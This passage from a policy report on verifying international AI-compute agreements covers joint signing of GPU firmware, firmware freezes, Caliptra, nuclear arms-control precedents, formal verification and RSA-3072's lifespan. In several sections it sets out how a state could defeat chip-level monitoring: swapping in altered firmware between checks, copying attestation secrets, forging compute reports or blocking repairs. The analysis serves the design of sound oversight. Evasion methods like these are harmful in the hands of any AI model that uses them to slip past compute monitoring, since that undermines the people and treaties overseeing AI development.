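| Signatures required out of five | Enough signers compromised in a year | Needed repair blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The 5% is only an illustration, but companies do lose signing keys. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus\$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, yet criminals used them to sign malware for Windows. In 2023 attackers who had broken into the PC maker MSI leaked private keys for signing its firmware, along with keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a PC's firmware at startup. Boot Guard relies on a key hash stored in fuses, so MSI could not simply replace those keys on PCs it had already sold. Neither leak is known to have included a key for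 data-center GPU firmware, and two cases are too few to estimate a yearly rate.

A thief may also keep quiet about a stolen key. If nobody notices the thefts or replaces any keys for ten years, each signer's chance of compromise reaches about 40%, and the chance that at least three of the five are compromised reaches about 32%. If the signers replace their keys every year, the ten-year risk is only about 1.2%. Joint signing therefore depends on being able to change the signer list for its benefit.

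### When signers fail together

The calculation also assumes that the signers fail independently. Suppose three of the five signers belong to one alliance and always follow its leading member. Those three can approve any update alone, and the other two cannot approve one without them. If the leading member has a 5% chance of compromise and a 10% chance of refusing a repair, the group of five has the same chances and is no safer than a single signer.

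Shared equipment can have a similar effect. Signers usually keep their keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign data without releasing the key. If all five buy the same model, and there is a 1% chance per year that someone finds a flaw exposing its keys, the risk rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. PC makers have had a problem of this kind. In 2024 researchers found that hundreds of PC models from several manufacturers relied on the same test key from the firmware supplier AMI, and that the key's private half had leaked.

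The signers should therefore come from rival states and use different equipment. A rule that only counts signatures can't ensure this, because three signatures from one alliance would satisfy it. The rule must also specify which groups need to be among the signers.

### A veto for each bloc

The simplest such rule would require a signature from each of two rival blocs, which gives both a veto. If each bloc acts as a single signer with the same probabilities as before, the results are:

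- The chance that both are compromised is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$.
- The chance that at least one refuses a needed repair is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 19\%$.

Compared with a single signer, the veto cuts the risk of an altered update to a twentieth but nearly doubles the risk of a blocked repair. For states that mainly fear each other, this may be a better rule than requiring three of five signers when most of the five belong to one alliance. The two blocs are also unlikely to conspire, since an update that helps one of them cheat would usually harm the other.

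Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist on a veto. In their basic version, a small number of major states or blocs must all sign each update, and smaller states could share one signature. However, the least worried signer limits how strict the rules can be, and a larger group of signers is more likely to include a state that sees little danger.

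The alternative is a vote, in which some states could have more votes than others. A majority could then target a minority, for example by slowing down a type of chip or AI model that one state mainly uses. If there are $n$ votes and an update needs $k$ to pass, a state needs $n - k + 1$ votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie write $n - k$, but withholding that many leaves $k$, which is enough to approve.) With 10 votes and a threshold of 7, a state would need 4. Some states might accept fewer if they aren't sure whether they will be in the majority or the minority.

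A veto is most dangerous when the state holding it has found a way to cheat. Suppose the prover discovers a flaw in the agreed firmware, $H_1$, that lets it forge reports. The prover then has a strong reason to block the vendor's repair, so the 10% chance that its bloc refuses to sign is far too low. If the bloc does refuse, a list verifier can protect itself by removing $H_1$ from its list, which requires nobody else's signature. It would no longer be deceived, but it would have no reports it could trust.

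Aarne and Petrie describe a worse outcome for chips that enforce rules as well as report. A state that had freed its own chips from the rules could block every change and leave its rivals bound by them. They think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states.

They also describe a way to share control in hardware. Each bloc could design and manufacture its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. A false counter in one bloc's firmware would make its processor's output differ from the other's. Both blocs would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, which might need several enclosures, one inside another, from different blocs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the security hardware might then add 10% to the cost instead of 5%.

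### Caliptra's two signatures

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, already requires two signatures on its own firmware. According to the project's main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the chip's vendor and its owner must both sign. The owner might be a cloud company that wants to test an update before any of its chips can run it.

CHIPS Alliance also describes how the boot ROM checks the signatures:

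1. The firmware image arrives with the public keys and signatures of both parties.
2. The boot ROM checks the vendor's key information against the hash in the fuses, and confirms that the vendor has not revoked its current key.
3. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the stored hash of the owner's keys, if the chip has one.
4. It verifies the vendor's and the owner's signatures on the image's header. Each party signs twice, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with a key meant to resist quantum computers.
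5. It applies rollback protection, then checks the hashes of the firmware itself.

If any of these checks fails, the image doesn't start. The owner can therefore block the vendor's updates, but only if the chip stores the hash of the owner's keys and gives it to Caliptra. Storing this hash is optional. Without it, the boot ROM takes the owner's key from the image, so a vendor could generate a new "owner" key, sign with both keys and start an update that the real owner never approved.

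A verifier could notice this, because Caliptra's attestation includes the hash of the owner's keys and shows whether that hash came from fuses. Under a treaty, the verifier should require a hash that came from fuses and check it on every chip. The verifier would still depend on the chip's startup code, which the chipmaker writes, to pass the correct value to Caliptra.

Another problem is that the owner would normally be on the prover's side, so Caliptra's two signatures would protect the prover against the vendor but leave the verifier without a signature of its own. The states could give the owner key to a joint body, or use a cryptographic method in which several parties together produce one signature. The chip would receive only an ordinary owner signature, so the states could adopt a rule such as three of five without changing Caliptra. In OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust,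 either the chip's creator or the current owner endorses a new owner's keys (*Ownership Transfer*). A treaty would have to prevent the creator from using such a power to replace the joint body.

Caliptra's signature rule also covers only part of a chip's firmware. In passive mode, the rest of the chip records hashes of its other firmware in Caliptra, and Caliptra reports them but doesn't decide whether that firmware may run. In subsystem mode, introduced with version 2, Caliptra also authorizes the other firmware. Chipmakers still write the parts specific to their product, as CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* explains. If a GPU's compute counter were in such a part, the states would have to confirm that this part also needed the owner's signature.

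Caliptra would help a verifier detect a bad update even after it has been replaced. Its firmware can change without a restart, so a prover might run an altered version for a week and then install the agreed one. Caliptra keeps a cumulative hash of every version it has run since the last full restart, and the firmware can't erase it. The verifier can compare this hash with a log of the updates and see that another version ran. A full restart clears the hash, so the verifier would also want to know when the chip last restarted.

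As of 2026, no AI accelerator maker appears to have publicly named a product that ships with Caliptra. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that cloud providers are increasingly building it in, but names no accelerator. When AMD (2026) launched its MI400 GPUs in July, it listed secure boot among their security features and did not mention Caliptra, which doesn't rule it out. NVIDIA helped found the project, and the Open Compute Project quotes the company's support for it. A verifier would therefore have to ask about each model.

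The Caliptra project shows how shared control can stay within one country. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA decide its major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's slide deck *Caliptra* (2025). No single company can change the design alone, but all four are American. Outside reviewers have audited the code, and because it is open, a foreign state could examine it too, but would have no vote.

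### Deadlock during an emergency

Joint signing is slowest when the parties trust each other least, and they may need an urgent repair during a crisis between them. Aarne and Petrie's proposal partly addresses this. Each update would expire after perhaps three months, or one month for the earliest versions, which are more likely to have bugs. If the parties can't agree on a new version in time, a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the current one, so that one state couldn't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

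But extending the old firmware doesn't fix its flaws. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw on March 1, the vendor has a fix on March 4, and the current firmware expires on March 31. If one state vetoes the fix and a majority extends the old firmware, the chips keep running with a publicly known flaw. If nobody extends it, all the chips stop on March 31, including those in countries that wanted the fix.

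Extensions also create a new way to cheat. All the parties might approve stricter firmware, after which one of them secretly signs an extension for the old version and uses it in some of its data centers. Those chips would have no way of knowing that newer firmware existed. Aarne and Petrie consider several remedies:

- The extension could require more signatures. With only three blocs, however, a majority means two, and those two could refuse in order to extract concessions from the third.
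- Chips could report their firmware version and refuse to go back to an older one. A state could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and run them in a secret data center.
- Each signing key could be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to approve two conflicting versions. The details still need research.

A chip with expired firmware could fall back to a restricted mode instead of locking up. This mode would still allow ordinary work but not the development of advanced AI. A state that was outvoted would then lose less, and might be more willing to give up its veto. Aarne and Petrie consider this mode too difficult for early versions. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the mode couldn't be revoked, nobody could fix a flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

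A deadlock is less serious for an agreement that relies only on reports, because the prover's chips can keep running. Meanwhile, the states can fall back on interim measures such as extra inspections, ideally agreed on before the crisis.

### Signers who can't read the code

A second signature adds little if the signer doesn't know what it is approving. If NVIDIA sent a foreign government an encrypted image, the government could confirm the hash and sign, but its role would be roughly that of a log's witness. A careful signer would refuse to sign. If being unable to read the image raised each signer's chance of refusing a repair from 10% to 30%, a rule requiring three of five signatures would block about 16% of repairs, up from 0.9%.

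One solution is to let every signer review the source code confidentially and reproduce the build, which would also make a log more useful. NVIDIA would then have to show its source code to engineers who work for, or at least answer to, a rival government. That is a much bigger request than publishing hashes, and the company might prefer to give up the market.

FlexHEG avoids some of this by requiring joint signing only for the guarantee processor, whose code is open, and letting the vendor sign the rest. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits directly on the data path into and out of the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne argue that it can then check the chip's work even if the chip's internals are not trusted.

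How well this works depends on the measurement. Petrie and Aarne suggest counting a chip's calculations by reading its performance counters, scanning the code it executes, or estimating from its power use. Performance counters are part of the AI chip, so altered NVIDIA firmware might be able to falsify them, and the vendor's signature would matter again. Estimates from power use are harder to fake but less exact. Petrie and Aarne also describe having the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results.

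Open code can hide weaknesses too. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, whose designs were public. They suggest that rival states design the system together and justify every choice to each other, because an unexplained choice is easier to challenge during that process than to detect afterwards. This would take time, but the resulting system should be much smaller and easier to review than a GPU's full firmware.

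### A joint power to disable chips

Signers who can issue licenses can also withhold them, and those who can change the rules can forbid almost anything. A group of states could use this power to force a competitor to share technology or damage its economy. NVIDIA's objection to controls that users can't remove would also apply to this arrangement.

The number of signatures required can limit abuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse. Changing the rules could still require every state's signature, so both disabling a chip and imposing a new rule would need consensus. The drawback is that one friendly state could keep a violator's chips running.

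Davidad would also require the chips to limit computation only according to disclosed policies, so that no authority has a secret way to shut down its rivals. Updates could also permanently rule out certain future policies. Aarne and Petrie doubt that such promises are easy to put into code, because a rule such as "future updates must not disadvantage a particular state" has no precise technical meaning.

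They also use a simple model to ask whether states would keep an agreement of this kind. If the value of cooperating is 1, a state has no reason to cheat as long as

$W \times (1 - c) \times q < 1$,

where $W$ is the value of winning an AI race, $c$ is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and $q$ is the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With $W = 1.5$ and $c = 0.1$, the agreement is stable as long as $q$ is below about 0.74. With $W = 2$, the limit falls to about 0.56, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic.

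Joint control over what chips may do can raise $q$. If a state secretly removes the restrictions on its own chips, its rivals can't do the same without collecting signatures or breaking the protection, so the cheater gains time. If the chips only report their use and don't restrict it, rivals can respond as soon as they detect the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, though if one were abandoned, a race could start very quickly because everyone's chips would be unrestricted.

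An agreement based only on reports doesn't need expiring licenses, and without them the signers can't disable a chip by failing to renew its license. They could still approve an update that added a license check, so the operator should remain free to decline updates. The report would show the verifier which version the chip was running, and the verifier could decide whether to keep accepting that version.

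## The case for freezing the firmware

Joint signing gives rival states a say in every update, but they could instead agree to have no updates. They would examine one version of the firmware, record its hash, and treat any other version on the prover's GPUs as a violation for as long as the agreement lasts.

Freezing the firmware moves most of the verifier's work to the start. The verifier could spend a year reviewing one image instead of rushing to review each release, and an altered update would achieve little if the verifier rejects every update. No state could withhold its signature to win concessions, because nobody would sign anything new. However, any flaw in the agreed version would remain.

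### What has to stay the same

A freeze has to cover every layer of firmware, because an altered lower layer could misreport the one above it. On a Hopper GPU, that means the FSP's firmware, the VBIOS, both GSP images, SEC2's firmware and, where the board has one, the external root of trust.

The GSP images come with the driver, so freezing them would probably tie the operator to one driver. New AI software often needs a recent driver, so after a few years the prover might be unable to run much of it. NVIDIA could release new drivers that work with the old firmware, but it would have to maintain that combination just for the treaty.

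Both states also need to trust the recorded hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier could produce them together, by emulating a correct startup on a system that keeps the prover's data confidential. Building the emulator for a Hopper GPU would require NVIDIA's help.

A correct hash on the day of an inspection doesn't show what the GPU ran the day before. Baker and colleagues list several ways to check that firmware has been present continuously:

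- a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware
- attestation requests at random times, with a deadline too short for swapping the firmware back
- electricity meters or other sensors outside the chip

Under a freeze, the counter would have to advance for any firmware other than the agreed version, because other firmware could also have a valid signature. Random requests don't need this counter, but they may not work in a data center with no outside network connection.

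### Rejecting updates or revoking the key

The states could enforce a freeze in two ways. In a freeze by inspection, the vendor keeps its signing key and the chips still accept new firmware, but the verifier rejects any report whose hash is not on the list described earlier. This method adds only a promise not to extend that list. The states can start it without changing the chips, and if they later agree on a repair, they only have to change the list.

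A freeze enforced by inspection works only if the verifier sees every change. If updatable firmware can access a GPU's attestation secret, which is unclear for Hopper, the vendor could sign an image whose only function is to copy the secret. The prover could run this image for ten minutes between two checks, reinstall the agreed firmware, and forge attestation reports from then on. An unwanted update could also raise the minimum version number and prevent the GPU from running the agreed firmware.

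In a freeze by revocation, the chip stops accepting the vendor's signature, so neither of these images would start. Baker and colleagues raise revocation for a chip whose designer the verifier doesn't trust. They write that "secure key revocation appears needed" to keep the designer from abusing its authority to sign updates, and they note that cryptographic systems commonly support it. They don't propose a freeze as such or explain what the chip would run afterwards.

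That needs some thought, because the agreed firmware has the vendor's signature too. A boot ROM that checks signatures at every startup would reject the agreed firmware as soon as someone revoked the key. There are at least two ways around this:

1. The chip stores the hash of the agreed image in fuses and starts only an image that matches. With SHA-384, this takes 384 fuses per image.
2. The states sign the agreed image with a new key, make the chip accept only that key, and destroy its private half.

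The second method needs fewer changes to an ordinary boot ROM, but both states would have to believe that nobody had kept a copy of the private key. The first method needs no secret. Existing GPUs might not support either method.

The revocation would also have to apply only to the prover's chips, since NVIDIA must still be able to update everyone else's. It would have to include any keys for debug firmware. New chips would need the same revocation before they entered the prover's data centers.

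Baker and colleagues list both firmware patches and key revocation as ways to deal with vulnerabilities. If the states freeze the firmware by revoking the vendor's key, they give up patches, because the chips will reject any update signed with that key.

### Sealed equipment in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds plutonium from a weapon, but the host country must keep the detailed measurements secret. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the object and shows only yes or no. Both sides have to trust the instrument's software.

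Between 1996 and 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to develop an instrument, the AVNG, that would check whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a design that comes close to frozen firmware. The specification put the software on memory chips that nobody could rewrite, removed every unnecessary function, and allowed no hard drives. The operator could control the system only through simple switches. Tamper-indicating cabinets enclosed the electronics, and a separate watchdog circuit cut the power if anyone opened the system while it was handling secret data.

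The watchdog had almost no connection to the measuring equipment, so the computers behaved the same way whether or not the object was secret. An inspector could therefore test them on ordinary material and expect the same behavior later. A compute counter would benefit from the same property. If the counter can't distinguish an inspector's test program from a real training run, a hidden function has no signal for behaving differently during the test.

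Even this small system was hard to get right. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and took a long time to track down. They considered letting the host read error codes on a private display. They also struggled to get enough suitable test material, because the inspector could check only unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike the real objects.

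The parties never finished deciding how to authenticate the equipment, or establish that it was genuine and gave true results. According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021), the United States or Russia would use undisclosed methods to examine any instrument the IAEA supplied, and the IAEA would then have to make sure that they had not tampered with it. If they rejected the instrument, they might not say why or even return it. The parties agreed that all three would have to take part in design, manufacture, testing and continuing authentication, but political support ran out before they could put this into practice. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, still counted authentication among its unresolved issues, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from VCDNP, a Vienna research center on disarmament.

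American and Russian scientists kept working on the AVNG and tested a prototype as late as 2010. Mayhew reports that the demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials. The IAEA would still have had to authenticate the system for itself.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began working together on a simpler information barrier, which only compares the amounts of two plutonium isotopes. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, describes two versions of the barrier's software. The team wrote one in Ada, a high-level language that a compiler translates into machine code, and the other in assembly code, which is much closer to machine code. They wanted to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. After testing the instrument on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, they modified it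 to make its results more accurate. If they had frozen the design before those tests, they would have had to keep the less accurate version.

Norway and the United Kingdom describe authenticating equipment and then keeping track of it as "elaborate and time-consuming processes". They stress that their instrument is a research tool that would be challenging to use in real inspections. The two governments were on good terms, and the device was battery-powered and built from standard components.

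In *Authentication Procedures*, the American experts Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) recommend that such equipment have simple hardware, complete documentation, and a minimal operating system or none. They add that an older processor may be better than a new one with many unneeded features. During inspections, the monitoring side would check that the installed firmware exactly matches a "golden copy", which is essentially the hash check in a freeze. But they also expect any complex system to need repairs and upgrades, so their version of a freeze allows these and requires the parties to authenticate the system again after each one.

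A modern GPU fits these recommendations badly because it has several processors with closed firmware and NVIDIA designed it to sell computing power. Kouzes and colleagues expect the cost of authentication to rise ever faster as the parties demand more confidence, and they don't expect the parties ever to reach certainty.

Random selection might transfer better. Both sides want to be the last to handle the measurement equipment, so *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes that they design it together and build several identical copies. The inspectors then choose one copy at random for use and another to take home and examine, and the rest stay under joint seal as spares. Data centers have thousands of identical GPUs to choose from. If 1% of them had altered hardware, a random sample of 300 would include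 at least one altered GPU about 95% of the time, though the verifier would still have to recognize the alteration. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can be "cumbersome and expensive". They also rule out black boxes and secret keys, both of which NVIDIA's GPUs contain.

Research on authentication had been going on for about 30 years when Benz and Tolk published *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* in 2018, and it continues. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) still describe authenticating hardware and software as a task for future treaties, and LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper on detecting tampering in gamma-ray detectors. These precedents support jointly examining a small device and then sealing it, but they give little reason to expect that two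 rivals could do this quickly with a GPU.

### A flaw that nobody may repair

The main objection to a freeze is that a flaw in the agreed version lasts as long as the agreement. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a proposal for licensing chips through firmware, notes that attackers could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on chips last updated before that release. A freeze by inspection puts every GPU under the agreement in a similar position.

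Every chip already contains some frozen firmware, its boot ROM, and the record of boot ROMs isn't reassuring. Baker and colleagues mention unpatchable flaws in Apple's. In 2018, researchers disclosed another in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch, and no update could remove it from consoles already sold. Both companies shipped these flaws even though a boot ROM is much smaller than the rest of a GPU's firmware and vendors have every reason to review it carefully.

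Updatable firmware can sometimes make up for a flaw in the frozen part. In early 2025, Google and AMD disclosed that AMD's server CPUs did not properly check signatures on microcode, the updatable code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. An attacker with administrator rights could load microcode that AMD had never approved. The faulty check was in read-only code, but AMD protected its customers with new microcode and firmware, which it could not have released under a complete freeze.

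Such discoveries are fairly regular in confidential computing for CPUs. Gu and colleagues cite twelve papers from 2022 or later on security flaws, eight about AMD's version and four about Intel's. Six of the twelve date from 2025 or 2026. They write that these vulnerabilities require timely firmware and microcode updates. The number of papers is only a rough guide to the number of flaws, since one paper can report several.

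There is less evidence about GPU security processors. NVIDIA's February 2025 bulletin for its eight-GPU Hopper boards listed two flaws, one in the board's management controller and one in the VBIOS, but none in the FSP, the GSP or SEC2. Those processors may have few flaws, or few people may be able to look for them because NVIDIA keeps their firmware closed. In September 2026, researchers removed limits that firmware had imposed on a version of NVIDIA's A100 sold for cryptocurrency mining.

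AI is also making flaws easier to find. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but that is not very reassuring here, because a state that used a flaw to falsify its reports would try to keep the flaw secret.

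The states could use the same AI tools to examine the firmware and fix what they find before freezing it. But the frozen version would still have to withstand attackers who keep getting better, and who three years later would have better tools than the states had.

Most flaws wouldn't matter to the verifier. A bug that crashes the GPU is the operator's problem, whereas one that exposes the attestation secret or resets the compute counter could ruin the agreement. If people find such serious flaws at an average rate of $r$ per year, independently of each other, the chance that at least one turns up during a freeze of $t$ years is

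$1 - e^{-rt}$.

| Serious flaws found per year | 1-year freeze | 5-year freeze | 10-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (one in 50 years) | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.1 (one in 10 years) | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.5 (one in 2 years) | 39% | 92% | 99% |

Nobody outside NVIDIA can say which row describes Hopper. The bottom row could plausibly describe the complete firmware of a GPU, and even the middle row would be a concern for a treaty meant to last a decade. A long freeze makes sense only if the states can get close to the top row, which probably requires freezing much less code.

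### Proofs for a small program

Formal verification can show that a program works on every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. The developers write a precise statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and then a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it. A fairly small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Each state could run its own checker, so it wouldn't matter whether a rival, the vendor or an AI model had written the proof.

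Until recently, formal verification took too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with Theorem. Claude had to patch bugs in some of the libraries first.

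One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The FSP, GSP and SEC2 are also RISC-V microcontrollers, according to Gu and colleagues. Attackers commonly take over firmware through memory errors, so ruling them out would remove a large class of serious flaws.

However, a proof only covers what is in the specification. Firmware with no memory errors could still contain a counter that skips every tenth calculation. For a treaty, the states would need to prove something like "the reported total is never lower than the number of operations the GPU performed". NVIDIA would have to give them an exact description of how the GPU performs and counts operations, and they would have to assume that the silicon matches it.

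The proof also has to apply to the image that the chip runs. If it covers only the source code, a faulty or compromised compiler could still produce a bad image. The British and Norwegian team faced a similar choice with Ada and assembly code.

Baker and colleagues favor formal verification for narrow designs and consider it hard to apply to complex ones, though they expect AI to reduce the cost. They also warn that the firmware being checked helps produce the chip's report, so a malicious image could conceal what it is. To detect this, inspectors might have to take some chips apart and scan the memory that holds the first startup code.

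All this favors a small program that the states write for the purpose over a frozen copy of NVIDIA's existing firmware. The program would have a counter, a clock and a way to sign reports, and the states could reasonably hope to prove it correct once and leave it alone. But it would have to measure the GPU's work without relying on NVIDIA's other firmware, a difficulty FlexHEG's designers also face.

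### How long RSA-3072 will last

Freezing the firmware also freezes its cryptography. On Hopper and Blackwell, the FSP checks an RSA-3072 signature before it starts the first GSP image. If the FSP's updatable firmware performs that check, NVIDIA could later replace RSA with another algorithm, but a freeze would prevent that change.

RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor the large number $N$ in the public key. The public record for factoring one of the RSA challenge numbers had been 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reported that the record was broken twice that month. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on GPUs. Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of data-center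 GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys.

That doesn't bring 3072-bit keys within reach, because the work grows very quickly with the size of the number. For the best-known method on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, it is roughly proportional to

$e^{1.92 \, (\ln N)^{1/3} \, (\ln \ln N)^{2/3}}$.

By this approximate formula, an 896-bit number takes about 7 times as much work as an 829-bit one. Compared with 896 bits, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work, but a 3072-bit number takes around $10^{17}$ times as much. The computing power available to an attacker would have to double about 57 times to make up that difference, which would take nearly six decades if it doubled every year.

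The September records came from running a known method on better hardware. A new method could make factoring easier without much warning, and so could a large quantum computer, which could factor numbers of this size efficiently. NIST's draft plan for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography, published in 2024, would disallow RSA signatures of every length after 2035. A ten-year agreement that froze RSA-3072 in 2027 would run past that date.

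The effect of a broken signature algorithm depends on how the states enforce the freeze. If the chips still rely on RSA, anyone who can factor the key can sign firmware for them. The verifier would see an unfamiliar hash, unless the forged firmware had first copied the attestation secret. If the chips instead compare the firmware with a hash stored in fuses, startup no longer depends on RSA.

The reports need signatures in either case. If someone broke the algorithm that signs them, the prover could forge a report without touching the firmware. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend quantum-resistant signatures for FlexHEG updates, and add that advances in AI could plausibly speed up quantum computing. States that want a long freeze should choose a quantum-resistant algorithm for the reports too, before the freeze.

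### Review dates, repairs and a permanent fallback

The states could limit the damage by scheduling dates to reconsider the freeze. With a review every 12 months, they would consider repairing a flaw discovered at a random time six months later, on average. A shorter interval would reduce the delay but bring back the frequent reviews that a freeze is supposed to avoid.

They also have to decide what happens if a review ends without agreement. Under an ordinary freeze, the old version stays in force. FlexHEG firmware would expire unless someone extended it, and in the simplest version Aarne and Petrie describe, one approver's signature would be enough to extend it. Chips that only report their use don't need to lock, so keeping the old version seems the better default, provided the verifier may stop relying on that version's reports when it learns of a serious flaw.

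Another compromise is to let the vendor fix named flaws but not add functions or improve performance. Reviewers would compare the new source code with the old and could concentrate on a few dozen changed lines. An ordinary release would take much more work to review, because NVIDIA might change thousands of lines for reasons unrelated to security.

A chip cannot distinguish a repair from any other change. A change to three lines might close one hole and open another, and the vendor could describe almost any change as a fix. Machine-checked proofs would help. If the agreed firmware came with a specification, the states could require a proof that the repaired version still satisfies it. They would then only have to argue about changes to the specification, which should be rare. If AI can write these proofs cheaply, the case for a strict freeze is weaker, because much of the work a freeze saves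 is re-examining the firmware after each repair.

Each repair should also raise the chip's minimum version number so that the prover can't return to the old firmware, as *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* recommends. It also suggests including that number in the attestation report if it isn't there already. The verifier could then confirm that each GPU had installed the repair and could no longer run the old firmware. But repairs require a working signing key, so this compromise doesn't work with a freeze by revocation unless signing authority passes to someone else, such as a group of joint signers.

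The states could also freeze only part of the system. In Davidad's original vision for FlexHEG, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, the rules on a chip would restrict all later rules. For example, no future update could make the chips start reporting information to an authority. The vision assumed a tamper-proof device with no software bugs. Petrie and colleagues came to think that key aspects of the vision were probably infeasible, technically and politically, at least for early versions.

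Petrie and Aarne discuss a more modest form, in which nobody can revoke the chip's restricted fallback mode. This mode would partly slow the chip down, but the owner could always use it, whatever the signers decided about newer firmware. This would protect a state that fears its rivals might use joint control to shut down its data centers.

It is hard to decide how much performance the fallback should allow. If it allows nearly full performance, a state that dislikes a new rule can avoid it by switching to the fallback, but if it allows very little, it hardly protects anyone. Petrie and Aarne also call it a major downside that nobody could repair the fallback without the user's help. Under a treaty, the user is the prover, which has good reason to refuse that help if a flaw in the fallback lets it run its chips at full speed undetected.

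## Would a home government order a changed update?

Logs, joint signatures and frozen firmware all take time and money, and states will accept these measures more readily if they think a home government might order its vendor to sign altered firmware. It matters whether the government has the legal power to give such an order, whether it has used that power, and whether other states believe it would, and the answers can differ. A government may hold a power for decades without using it, and a rival may refuse a treaty because it fears an order that no law allows.

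What Washington might want also depends on whose chips are under inspection. If the United States is the prover, Washington might want NVIDIA's firmware to underreport computation, and American operators would willingly install it. If China is the prover, Washington might want to locate, disable or spy on the chips, and Chinese operators would have to install the update. Most of the public evidence concerns the second situation or ordinary police work. No government is publicly known to have ordered a vendor to falsify measurements that another state relied on under a treaty.

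### The 2016 order to Apple

In the closest precedent, Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge in California, ordered Apple on February 16, 2016, to help the FBI get into a single iPhone 5C. Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino the previous December, had used the phone for his county government job. The county owned it and agreed to the search, but nobody had the passcode.

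The phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and its software added growing delays between guesses. The judge ordered Apple to help the FBI with three things:

- bypassing or turning off the automatic erasure
- entering passcodes electronically instead of by hand
- removing the delays that the software added

A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values. The hardware allowed one guess about every 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try them all in under 14 minutes.

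The order also suggested that Apple write and sign a software image that would run in the phone's working memory without changing the stored data. The FBI couldn't do this itself because an iPhone, like an NVIDIA GPU, starts only software signed by its vendor. The image would contain the phone's unique identifier, so it would run only on that phone. A vendor could restrict altered GPU firmware to chosen chips in much the same way.

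The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court had relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record which numbers a suspect dialed. Prosecutors argued that Apple was just as closely involved, because its software blocked a lawful search and nobody else could sign a replacement. They said Apple could keep the replacement on its own premises and destroy it afterwards.

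Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that:

- Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power and had not done so.
- The telephone company had only used equipment it already had, while Apple would have to create a product it considered dangerous.
- Code is a form of speech, so forcing Apple to write and sign it would violate the First Amendment.
- The software would not stay limited to one phone, because other prosecutors were already waiting with similar requests.

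An Apple manager estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. GPU firmware is different, but the estimate suggests a vendor that chose to obey could produce an altered image in weeks rather than years.

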